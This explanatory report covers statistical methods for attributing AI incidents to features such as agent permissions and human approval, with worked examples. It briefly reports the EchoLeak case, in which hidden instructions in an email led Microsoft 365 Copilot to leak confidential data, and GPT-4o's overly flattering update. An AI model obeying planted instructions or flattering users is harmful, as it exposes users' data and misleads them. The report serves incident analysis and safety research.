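# How regression, causal discovery and experiments attribute AI safety incidents to deployment features and training choices

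## What it means to attribute an incident to a feature

Incident attribution means working out why an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and which choices about the system were responsible. Some of these choices are deployment features, which people can change without retraining the system, such as its permissions, its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer supplies with every use), or whether a human approves its actions. Others are training choices, such as the mix of data, the size of the model or its safety training. Analysts use three methods to attribute incidents. Regression estimates how an outcome varies with several features at once. Causal discovery uses an algorithm to search for cause-and-effect structures that fit the data. In experiments, someone changes a feature on purpose and records what follows.

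Suppose a company runs AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf through tools such as a browser or a command line. The company logs more harmful actions per hundred sessions when agents have broad permissions than when they have narrow ones. Would narrower permissions reduce the harm?

Teleport (2026), a company that sells identity and access controls, commissioned interviews with 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders. Organisations whose AI systems had excessive access reported an incident rate of 76%, against 17% among those that limited access to what the task required. The press release's headline uses the verb "drive", which implies causation. The full report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, calls access the "single most predictive factor" for incidents. The survey supports only this weaker claim about prediction.

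### Predicting, changing and explaining

A feature predicts incidents if knowing its value helps someone guess where incidents will occur. It has an effect on incidents if changing it would change their rate. It caused a particular incident if that incident would not have happened without it. A feature can predict incidents without affecting their rate or causing any particular one.

Teleport also found that the organisations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of their less confident peers. An insurer could reasonably use confidence to set a premium, but making security chiefs less confident would probably not prevent incidents unless it led them to change something else. The comparisons for access and confidence have the same statistical form, but access is a far more plausible cause because of what we know about how attacks work.

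The gap between 76% and 17% has other possible explanations, and Teleport supplies one. It reports that over-privileged AI systems typically sit on fragmented identity systems full of static credentials, such as long-lived passwords and keys, and that static credentials are associated with incident rates 20 points higher. Messy infrastructure could therefore produce both the excessive access and the incidents. Exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, may also differ. Teleport's percentages compare organisations, and an organisation that gives its agents wide access may run many more of them.

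*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) draws the same distinctions for statistics in general. Forecasting needs only good data on similar cases. Deciding what to do requires a forecast for each of two options, which is harder because the people who chose an option may differ from those who did not. Explaining a single past case is an odder problem still, because the analyst already knows that the feature was present and that the harm occurred, but not whether the feature caused the harm.

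### The vocabulary of causes

A handful of terms from causal inference make these distinctions usable.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The change in the outcome that would follow from setting a feature to another value | Removing write access lowers harmful actions from 4 to 3 per 100 sessions |
| Confounder | A common cause of the feature and the outcome, which makes them move together even if the feature does nothing | Hard tasks lead staff to grant broad permissions and also give the agent more ways to go wrong |
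| Mediator | A variable through which the feature acts on the outcome | Broad permissions lead to more tool calls, and the extra calls do the damage |
| Collider | A variable that two others both cause; holding it fixed creates an association between them | Broad permissions and harmful actions each trigger a security review, so among reviewed sessions the link between them is distorted |
| Adjustment set | The variables an analyst holds fixed in order to isolate an effect | Task difficulty and the user's experience |
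| Causal graph | Variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, without loops | Difficulty → permissions, difficulty → harm, permissions → harm |

Analysts should expect confounding in AI deployments because people choose features to suit the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, on the company's public API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of agent actions on minimal-complexity tasks and 67% of those on high-complexity tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. If complex tasks go wrong more often, human approval will look protective in such data even if the approver accepts every action without checking it.

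### Seeing and setting

If X is the feature and Y is the outcome, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome among cases where the feature happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of the outcome if somebody set the feature to x in every case, whatever value it would otherwise have had. *Position* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) defines confounding as any difference between these two probabilities.

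An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half the company's sessions involve hard tasks, 5% of hard sessions and 1% of easy ones end in a harmful action, and permissions do not affect the outcome of any session. Staff grant broad permissions in three quarters of the hard sessions and one quarter of the easy ones. The logs will show harmful actions in 4% of broad-permission sessions (three quarters of 5% plus one quarter of 1%) and 2% of narrow-permission sessions. Broad permissions appear to double the risk, but setting every agent to narrow permissions would leave the overall rate at its current 3%.

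An analyst who has recorded task difficulty can recover the right answer from the same logs by using the adjustment formula, where Z is the adjustment set:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

To adjust for difficulty, an analyst finds the incident rate for the feature value within each level of difficulty, then averages those rates, weighting each by that level's share of all sessions. The raw comparison is misleading because it weights each rate by the level's share of the sessions that had the feature.

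Confounding can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In an example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so higher doses are associated with longer headaches even if aspirin shortens every headache. Similarly, a company that requires human approval only for its most dangerous workflows may find that workflows with approval have more incidents, even if approval reduces them.

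Statisticians disagree about whether the do-notation is necessary. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed it, holds that causal questions need a vocabulary beyond that of statistics, while the statistician Andrew Gelman finds that the causal framing complicates problems. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probability is enough if you write one model covering both the world as observed and the world after the intervention, and state which parts the two share. They call the do-notation a convenient shorthand. The choice matters little for judging an attribution, because both approaches require the same assumptions about what would stay the same when the feature changes. Dawid and Musio point out that such assumptions are generally untestable in practice.

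### Choosing what to hold fixed

Adjustment works only with the right variables, and adding more can make an estimate worse. Given a causal graph, an analyst can use Pearl's back-door criterion to find which sets of variables are sufficient. A back-door path is a route between feature and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the feature, such as permissions ← difficulty → harm. A set satisfies the criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that the feature affects, directly or indirectly. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) states that, under these conditions, "doing" X (setting the feature) is the same as "seeing" X (observing it) among cases with the same values of the variables in the set.

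*Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the rules for when a path is blocked. Holding fixed a common cause, or a middle link in a chain, blocks the path through it. A path through a collider is already blocked, but holding the collider fixed opens it.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) lists three purposes for the criterion: to block spurious paths, to leave genuine causal paths alone, and to add no new spurious ones. In the permissions example, that means adjusting for task difficulty but not for the number of tool calls or the security review. The number of tool calls is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide the mechanism by which permissions do harm. The review is a collider. An analyst can condition on a collider unintentionally because, as *Causal evidence in health decision making* warns, colliders may be related to missing data. For example, if a company keeps logs only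 of reviewed sessions, any analysis of those logs conditions on the review.

The criterion assumes the causal graph is correct. If users' carelessness leads to both broad permissions and harm, but nobody has measured it or included it in the graph, the calculation will return a wrong estimate with no sign of error.

### DeepMind's six questions

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) applied this way of thinking to AI agents some years before companies deployed such agents widely. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, they posed six questions about small agents in grid worlds and argued that observation alone could answer none of them.

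Their clearest case uses a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A only on mazes where the floor indicated which side the reward was on, and agent B on all four combinations of floor and reward side. In mazes where the floor did indicate the side, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. The researchers then placed the reward independently of the floor. When they put it on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, little better than chance, because it had been following the floor.

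The researchers used similar manipulations for the remaining questions. To find out whether an agent remembered a cue or just followed the nearest wall, they pushed it to the opposite wall midway. An agent without internal memory, which had reached the correct end at least 97% of the time, now did so in about 11% of cases after one cue and under 1% after the other. Another agent collected 96.5% of rewards in its usual test rooms but only 23% when they moved the reward to the far side. In a corridor where one agent led and another copied its steps, observation alone left each equally likely to be the leader. When they pushed the red agent left and the blue one went right, the probability that blue was leading rose to 0.823. For an agent that had to fetch a key when a door was shut, they traced the door's influence on the reward through a mediator, picking up the key. The sixth question, about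 what an agent would have done if a different gate had been open, concerns a single case, and they could answer it only by comparing the agent with reference agents they had trained themselves.

The argument holds for these cases but is too strong as a general rule. In the ordinary mazes, each floor type always appeared with the reward on the same side, so there was no grass-floored maze with the reward on the other side to compare with. If the logs had contained all four combinations and recorded the floor type, the adjustment formula would have exposed agent A without any intervention. Déletang and colleagues concede in a footnote that observation sometimes reveals part of a causal structure. Causal discovery builds on that possibility, though it usually ends with an equivalence class, a set of graphs that the data cannot distinguish. The company with the permissions problem should therefore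 check whether its logs contain any hard tasks done with narrow permissions. If they do not, no formula can supply the comparison, and the company will have to create it, most cleanly through a randomised experiment.

DeepMind's researchers also had a simulator that could rewind an episode, and their subjects were simple enough that the researchers could identify the floor as the confounder by eye. They doubted that analysts could generally rely on this, and said the main difficulty of their method was finding the right hypotheses.

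### Where candidate causes come from

For agents built on language models, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a systematic list of hypotheses, modelled on the schemes aviation investigators use. System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same across uses: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that passes inputs, outputs and tool calls to and from the model). Contextual factors are specific to a deployment and include how the task is defined, the tools, and the information the agent meets. Excessive tool access, which the company suspects, is a contextual factor. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use this term for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

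They treat cognitive errors as the factors closest to the incident, caused by the other two kinds of factor, which makes them mediators in causal terms. If an investigator writes "the agent misread the instruction", the misreading is a step between a cause and the incident. An analyst who adjusts for misreadings while estimating the effect of a system prompt will therefore remove part of that effect. System factors include both training choices, such as data and learning methods, and prompts. This difference matters for remedies because a deployer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon.

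Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. They find a possible cause in every category: scaffolding that did not filter the malicious input or the harmful output, an inbox open to attackers' messages, and a model that either failed to recognise the commands as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. These are hypotheses, which the framework generates but does not test. Public information is not enough to determine which are correct; that would require activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and documentation of the defences before and after the patch.

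Sometimes an incident has no single cause. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the behavior.

### Whether the feature caused this incident

After a serious incident, people want an explanation of that incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) distinguishes analysis of a single incident from analysis across many. Official reporting forms tend to focus on single incidents. People filling in the European Commission's template give the likely cause, and those filling in the OECD's state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

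Courts have long faced the same demand. Dawid and Musio describe a suit by more than three thousand women who said that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and found the specific claim unproven in both test cases.

Under the usual standard, the "but for" test, an incident is attributed to a feature if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying the test requires choosing an alternative to compare the feature with. Suppose an agent with administrator rights deletes a database. Those rights were surely necessary for the deletion if the alternative is read-only access, but perhaps not if it is write access with a confirmation prompt that the user habitually clicks through.

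Once the alternative is fixed, the quantity of interest is the probability of necessity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines this as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the feature, given that both occurred. Suppose exposure to a feature is as good as random and raises the risk of an incident from 2% to 4%. In 1,000 sessions with the feature there are 40 incidents, and without it the same sessions would have had 20. At most 20 of the 40 incidents would therefore have happened anyway, so the feature was necessary for at least half of them. In general, the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the feature divided by the risk without it.

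The feature caused exactly half of the 40 incidents only if it never prevents one. Broad permissions might well prevent some, for instance by letting an agent read the log that reveals its mistake. If the feature prevents all 20 incidents that would have occurred without it, then it caused all 40 that did occur. The data are therefore consistent with any share from 50% to 100%. More sessions of the same kind will not narrow this range, because no one can observe the same session both with and without the feature. For the same reason, a risk ratio below 2 does not show that the feature probably didn't cause a given incident. If the incident rate rises from 2% to 3%, the feature caused at least one third of the incidents and could have caused all of them.

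This reasoning is valid only if the exposure is as good as random. In the invented logs above, the risk also doubled from 2% to 4%, but the permissions caused none of the incidents. Applying the bound to Teleport's percentages gives at least 78% for the organisations with excessive access, but that figure is uninformative until someone has accounted for differences in the organisations' underlying infrastructure.

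Combining an experiment with records of ordinary use can reveal more than either does alone. Tian and Pearl invent a drug trial with 16 deaths per 1,000 among patients assigned the drug and 14 per 1,000 among the rest. The trial alone suggests that the drug was necessary in about one death in eight. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users died. Together, the figures imply that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because terminal patients had avoided it. The lower bound on the probability that a feature was necessary for the harm is the overall harm rate in ordinary use minus the rate when everyone goes without the feature, all divided by the share of all cases that had both the feature and the harm. For the company's invented logs, that is (3% − 3%) / 2%, or zero, as it should be.

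Two complications are common with AI systems. First, logs may not show whether the feature was switched on. In that case, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability, given the harm, that the feature was present. Second, several features can each be necessary for the same incident, so percentages of blame need not add up to 100. EchoLeak, for example, needed both a malicious email and an assistant with access to confidential data.

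For a single incident, then, we can usually only place the probability that the feature caused it within a wide interval, and even the lower end of that interval depends on an unconfounded estimate of the risk ratio. That estimate and the company's decision about permissions both concern rates across many cases, so the rest of this report discusses rates.

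## Assembling data on incidents and on ordinary use

Anyone comparing incident rates needs records of both incidents and ordinary use. Public records cover incidents fairly widely but include hardly any ordinary use. Developers' logs cover ordinary use well, though outsiders rarely see them.

### The public record

Members of the public submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, mostly with news reports as evidence, and editors review the submissions. Incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026, but they do not follow the order of events. One case added that month concerned a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local station had reported in October 2022.

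*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that this sourcing over-represents attention-grabbing events, so the mix of incident types may not match their real frequency. It adds that one entry may describe a single injury or a journalist's composite of many, and that outsiders generally cannot tell which model a system used, which rules out most attribution to training choices. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by the database's own editors, treats uncertainty about causes and technical details as unavoidable.

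The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses only news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep between 10 and 30 as incidents or hazards (the page gives both figures). The system adds articles to an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to be entered as a separate event, so a long-running scandal can inflate the count.

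A third resource, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, adds labels to existing reports. Its *How is AI harming us?* describes a language-model pipeline that has classified about 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity. The severity scale covers 13 kinds of harm. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. The labels make the reports easier to search, but they can't add facts that the journalist didn't have.

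Pooling the databases adds incidents but leaves the same gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents themselves. For 865 of the 1,901, the study had no date for when the harm began, so it used the date in the database.

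Mandatory reporting may eventually help, though mostly without making the data public. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the EU's rules as of May 2026 sent reports to several authorities that had no duty to combine or publish them. California's law covered only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents, and New York's will do the same from 2027.

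### What developers' logs add

Developers and deployers can count their sessions, look up the permissions in force during each one, and retrieve the sessions in which nothing went wrong. No public database provides any of this information. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn about causes, and may not use the best methods of causal analysis.

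Private logs are incomplete too. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that six explicitly commit to monitoring outputs, though internal practice may go further. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A company that counts only its monitors' alerts would miss these incidents. Some harms never appear in a log, such as those that occur when a user follows bad advice a week later.

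| Record | What it offers | What it lacks for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | Many kinds of harm across many companies | Exposure, incident-free sessions, and usually the model, prompt and permissions |
| Language-model labels on those databases | Standard categories for searching and counting | The same things, with labelling errors added |
| Reports to regulators | More technical detail on serious events | Incident-free sessions, minor events and public access |
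| Developers' private logs | Exposure, incident-free sessions and exact configurations | Undetected harms, harms outside the product, and access for outsiders |

### Why a file of incidents cannot give an effect

Suppose 80% of the incidents in a file involve agents with broad permissions. If 80% of all sessions also have broad permissions, the incident rate is the same with and without them. If only half of sessions do, the rate is four times as high with broad permissions. If 95% do, the rate is about a fifth as high with broad permissions. The file is identical in all three cases, so the analyst can't determine from it alone which case applies.

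Dividing incident reports by the number of sessions corrects for differences in usage, but not for differences in how often incidents are reported. Suppose two products each have one true incident per 10,000 sessions. Product A has 50 million sessions and 5,000 incidents, of which 2% reach a public database. Product B has 5 million sessions and 500 incidents, of which 10% reach it, perhaps because journalists follow B more closely. The database then holds 100 reports about A and 50 about B, so A looks twice as dangerous. Dividing by sessions gives 2 reports per million for A and 10 per million for B, which makes B look five times worse even though their true incident rates are the same.

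The arithmetic behind both mistakes is a product of three terms:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

Mengesha and colleagues build their monitoring method on this separation. The analyst first fixes a question of the form "among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per year?" and then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure is rising. Using the same source for both periods also removes a constant reporting bias, since if 2% of events are reported in each year, that share cancels out of the trend. The analyst must abstain when experts cannot narrow an estimate to within two orders of magnitude.

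Mengesha and colleagues' own trial shows how easily the assumption of a constant share can fail. They asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users seeking support. Using a language model, they found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those entries represented 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. These three presumably account for nearly all of the increase, which would then mostly reflect the availability of a new statistic. Mengesha and colleagues use such counts only as a lower bound on harm, which seems right.

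Autonomous cars allow a more direct check, because companies testing them in California must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant match. The researchers also sorted each month into a phase of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed on the phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

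Some of that mismatch is due to differing definitions, because minor collisions such as a scraped bumper are reportable but not newsworthy. Even so, anyone using the news-based series to track collisions would have learned almost nothing about them.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that more cars on the road, rather than more dangerous cars, account for the incidents, because driving grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade while monthly incident counts stayed low. This is plausible but less certain than it sounds. Reported incidents per million miles fell between late 2020 and late 2024, but a trend at least that steep would appear about 27% of the time if the rate were constant. The argument also assumes that companies seldom make their cars less safe. And since the incident counts came from news coverage, the rate could equally have fallen because journalists stopped writing about minor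 crashes.

### A study of workplace incidents

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the causes of incidents from a public database. They hypothesized that incidents happen when an AI system's traits differ from those workers want for the task. They surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 work tasks, using twelve pairs of opposed traits, such as imaginative versus practical and fast versus explainable.

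OpenAI's GPT-5 then read the 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025. It classed 286 as workplace incidents, and 214 of those involved a task from the survey. For each task, the model used the news reports to answer whether the system showed the opposite of a trait that workers preferred, and whether the incident would still have occurred if the system had shown the preferred trait. If the first answer was yes and the second was no, misalignment between workers and systems counted as the cause. This was the result for 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. The most common mismatch was a basic system where workers wanted a precise one.

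The word "caused" therefore reflects a language model's judgment, based on newspaper articles, about what would have happened in circumstances nobody observed. Two researchers checked the model's answers on 100 incidents and agreed with them closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is good evidence that people reading the same articles reach the same view, but it is no evidence that the view is correct.

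A more serious problem is that the study includes no work that went without incident. AI systems may also be too basic for workers' taste in 84% of the tasks that go fine, in which case the mismatch would not predict incidents. The traits also come close to redescribing the failures. When a lawyer files case law that an AI system invented, almost any reader will agree that the system was too imaginative and that a practical one would not have invented the cases. Each incident is also judged on twelve pairs of traits, and a mismatch on any one pair is enough for the incident to count as a mismatch.

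The study attributes 73.6% of the misaligned tasks to developers, although its counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5%. It counted a task in this group if the developers it surveyed preferred a trait that workers did not want. These developers were recruited for general AI expertise, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the builders of the systems in the news intended.

The results are still useful as hypotheses. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that the main mismatch in legal work was overly imaginative systems, and a law firm could test whether a stricter configuration reduces invented citations. To test the general claim from records alone, researchers would have to collect uneventful uses of AI for the same tasks and rate the systems' traits in the same way.

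### Sampling sessions without incidents

Epidemiologists have long used case-control studies to investigate rare diseases without collecting data on a whole population. In a case-control study of AI incidents, the analyst takes the sessions with incidents as cases and adds a sample of controls from the same population of sessions.

Suppose the company with the permissions problem has 10 million sessions and 1,000 incidents. The analyst cannot read 10 million transcripts to find out what permissions each agent really had, so they examine all 1,000 incidents and a random sample of 4,000 sessions.

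| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with incidents | 600 | 400 |
| Sampled control sessions | 1,200 | 2,800 |

The odds ratio is (600 / 400) ÷ (1,200 / 2,800) = 3.5. From the controls, the analyst can also estimate the missing denominator by reading 5,000 transcripts in total instead of 10 million: about 30% of all sessions, or 3 million, had broad permissions. That gives 2 incidents per 10,000 sessions with broad permissions and 0.57 per 10,000 without, which is also a ratio of 3.5.

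The way the analyst draws the controls determines what the odds ratio estimates. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, distinguishes three methods. Controls drawn only from people who never became cases give the ratio of odds. Controls drawn from everyone at the start, including future cases, give the ratio of risks. Controls drawn in proportion to time at risk give the ratio of rates. In Pearce's invented example, where 22.5% of people fall ill, the three ratios are 2.43, 2.00 and 2.18. At one incident per 10,000 sessions, they are practically identical. The choice matters for more common outcomes, such as an unwanted behaviour that appears in a third of test runs. For such outcomes, it is best to draw controls from all runs, because this gives a risk ratio, which is easier to interpret.

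For a comparison of incidents with ordinary use to be valid, the controls must come from sessions that would have entered the incident data had they gone wrong. If only business customers can report incidents, free users cannot serve as controls.

Cases and controls must also both be selected independently of the feature. The cases from products A and B violate this condition. If the feature is "being product B" and controls are sampled perfectly, the odds ratio is (50 / 100) ÷ (5 / 50) = 5, although the true ratio is 1. Case-control sampling supplies the missing exposure data but does not correct for unequal reporting. If a company reviews broad-permission sessions more closely than other sessions, it will find a larger share of their incidents, and its odds ratio will be too high by a factor equal to the ratio of the two detection rates.

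When a feature is spreading, the estimate from a case-control study can depend on when the controls are sampled. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) shows that the odds ratio equals the rate ratio if the true ratio stays constant and the analyst both matches controls to cases by time and accounts for the matching in the analysis. Without matching, the share of the population with the feature must also stay constant. In one of the paper's examples, the true ratio is 2.5 throughout, but the feature spreads quickly over three weeks and the unmatched odds ratio is 2.31. If the true ratio climbs from 1.25 to 5 over the same period, the overall rate ratio is 3.34, the matched estimate is 3.02 and the unmatched estimate is 2.61. These errors are modest compared with those from biased reporting, but AI companies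 often change models and settings, so sampling each control from the same day as its case is an easy precaution.

Even a valid odds ratio describes only an association, which riskier tasks may explain. The next section covers the use of regression to address this problem.

### What to log, and when

The analyst can only compare what somebody recorded, and the order of recording matters almost as much as the content.

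| When to record | Fields |
|---|---|
| At the start of the session | Time; versions of the model, system prompt and scaffolding; permissions, tools and approval rule in force; user's experience; type and difficulty of the task, judged from the request alone |
| During the session | Each tool call, human approval and change of permissions, with its time |
| When harm occurs | What happened, how severe it was, and when it began |
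| Afterwards | Who or what detected the harm, and when; whether anyone reviewed the session, and why; later changes to the system |
| When drawing the sample | The probability that this session had of being selected |

If the company narrows an agent's permissions after an incident and an analyst later looks them up in the current settings, the analyst will wrongly record the incident as happening under narrow permissions. With enough such cases, broad permissions will appear to protect against harm. Ratings of task difficulty can be biased in a similar way, because a reviewer who knows that a task ended badly may rate it as harder than it looked beforehand. The fields recorded during a session have their own row because tool calls and approvals may be mediators.

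Dates are often uncertain, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. They also warn that logs of user data raise privacy problems that pseudonyms do not fully solve. Case-control sampling reduces these problems slightly, because the company can keep full transcripts only for incidents and sampled controls, and just counts and settings for everything else, provided it draws the controls before deleting the other transcripts.

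### Errors in machine-made labels

With thousands of transcripts or reports to read, most analysts now use language models to label them. The accuracy of the labels varies greatly by category. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models vote on labels for 6,639 records, mostly security advisories, using a list of 20 risk categories, and then checked the labels by hand. Precision, the share of records given a label that actually belong in that category, was 93% for prompt injection and 13% for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings.

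An analyst can correct a count if a hand-checked sample supplies both precision and recall, the share of true cases that the labeller finds:

true count ≈ labelled count × precision ÷ recall

With 800 labelled records, 13% precision and 50% recall, the corrected count is 208 (800 × 0.13 / 0.50). Lambros and Wilson use a statistical model to account for uncertainty in precision and recall, and the plausible ranks for some categories span ten or more places. All 323 of their direct precision checks were on security records, so the correction for news-based harm reports relies on an assumption.

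The human labels used to judge models are sometimes unreliable. In *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a pilot check by the MIT tracker's team, two experts classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31 on a kappa scale that gives credit for near misses, so the several models that matched or beat that figure met a low standard. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance against the experts' agreed labels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level after the team revised the instructions, but they tested the revision on the same ten incidents they had used to write it.

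The effect of labelling errors on an estimate depends on which sessions are mislabelled. If a model gets the permissions wrong in 10% of sessions, whether or not there was an incident, the cases in the earlier example split 580 to 420 and the controls 1,360 to 2,640, and the odds ratio drops from 3.5 to 2.7. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this. The true share with the feature is (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate). For the cases, this gives (0.58 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.60, which is the true share.

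Mislabelled outcomes distort results more when incidents are rare. Suppose a monitor catches all 1,000 true incidents in 10 million sessions but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, and the ratio between broad and narrow permissions falls from 3.5 to about 1.1. A real effect nearly disappears even though the monitor is right 99.9% of the time. The company should have people confirm the 11,000 flagged sessions before treating any of them as cases.

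Labelling errors that depend on the outcome can also create or exaggerate effects. If a model labels whole transcripts, and the deleted database at the end leads it to mislabel a fifth of the narrow-permission incidents as broad, the odds ratio rises from 3.5 to about 5. Researchers can guard against this by cutting off each incident transcript before the harm, cutting the controls at comparable points, and not telling the labeller which sessions went wrong. The hand-checked sample should include both incidents and controls, because an error rate measured only on incidents cannot show whether the labeller treats controls differently.

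## Using regression to estimate a feature's effect

Companies tend to require human approval where a mistake would cost most, so the sessions with approval are riskier to begin with. Regression is the usual way to separate the effect of approval from that of the riskier work. Suppose a company has logged 20,000 agent sessions and sorted them by stakes:

| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
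| Low-stakes sessions | 2 incidents in 1,000 (0.2%) | 36 in 9,000 (0.4%) |
| High-stakes sessions | 160 in 8,000 (2%) | 80 in 2,000 (4%) |
| All sessions | 162 in 9,000 (1.8%) | 116 in 11,000 (1.05%) |

Approval halves the risk of an incident in both high-stakes and low-stakes sessions. It looks harmful when all sessions are combined, because incidents are then more common with approval than without it. This happens because eight in nine approved sessions were high-stakes, compared with two in eleven of the others.

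An analyst can apply the adjustment formula by hand when there is a single yes-or-no confounder. Each level of stakes accounts for half of all sessions, so the incident rate would be 1.1% if every session had approval (half of 0.2% plus half of 2%) and 2.2% if none did. Statisticians call these standardised rates. Ten yes-or-no confounders would split the sessions into 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty, and the analyst would need a model to estimate the incident rates in those groups.

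### The logistic model

For a yes-or-no outcome the standard choice is logistic regression. It works with odds, the probability of an incident divided by the probability of no incident, and sets their logarithm equal to a sum of terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × approval + β₂ × high stakes

Here p is the probability of an incident in a session, and "approval" and "high stakes" each equal 1 for yes and 0 for no. Log odds can take any value, so the model never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. Software chooses the coefficients that make the logged outcomes most probable, which for this table are about −5.52, −0.71 and 2.34.

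Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The odds ratio for approval is 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.64, so at a given level of stakes, the odds of an incident with approval are about half the odds without it. If the analyst leaves stakes out of the model, the odds ratio is 1.72.

Odds ratios are close to risk ratios only when the outcome is rare. They are also noncollapsible, which means that the odds ratio for a whole group need not be an average of the odds ratios for its parts. Suppose researchers add a line to the system prompt in a random half of their test runs, and it raises the rate of an unwanted behaviour from 20% to 50% on easy tasks and from 50% to 80% on hard ones. The odds ratio is 4 for each kind of task. If half the tasks are of each kind, the overall rate rises from 35% to 65%, which is an odds ratio of about 3.45. Confounding does not explain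 the difference, because the researchers assigned the line at random.

In logistic regression, adding a variable to the model can shift the feature's coefficient by more than 10% without any confounding, as Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) show in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. Many analysts treat any variable that causes such a shift as a confounder, so they would count task difficulty as one in the example above, where adding it moves the coefficient by 12%. Schuster and colleagues recommend choosing confounders from knowledge of the subject, ideally when designing the study.

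Reporting risks is usually better because they do not have this quirk. The analyst uses the fitted model to predict every session's risk with approval set to 1, then again with approval set to 0, and averages each set of predictions. For the company's logs, the averages are the same as before, 1.1% with approval and 2.2% without. Approval would prevent 11 incidents per 1,000 sessions, which the company can weigh against the cost of the approvers' time.

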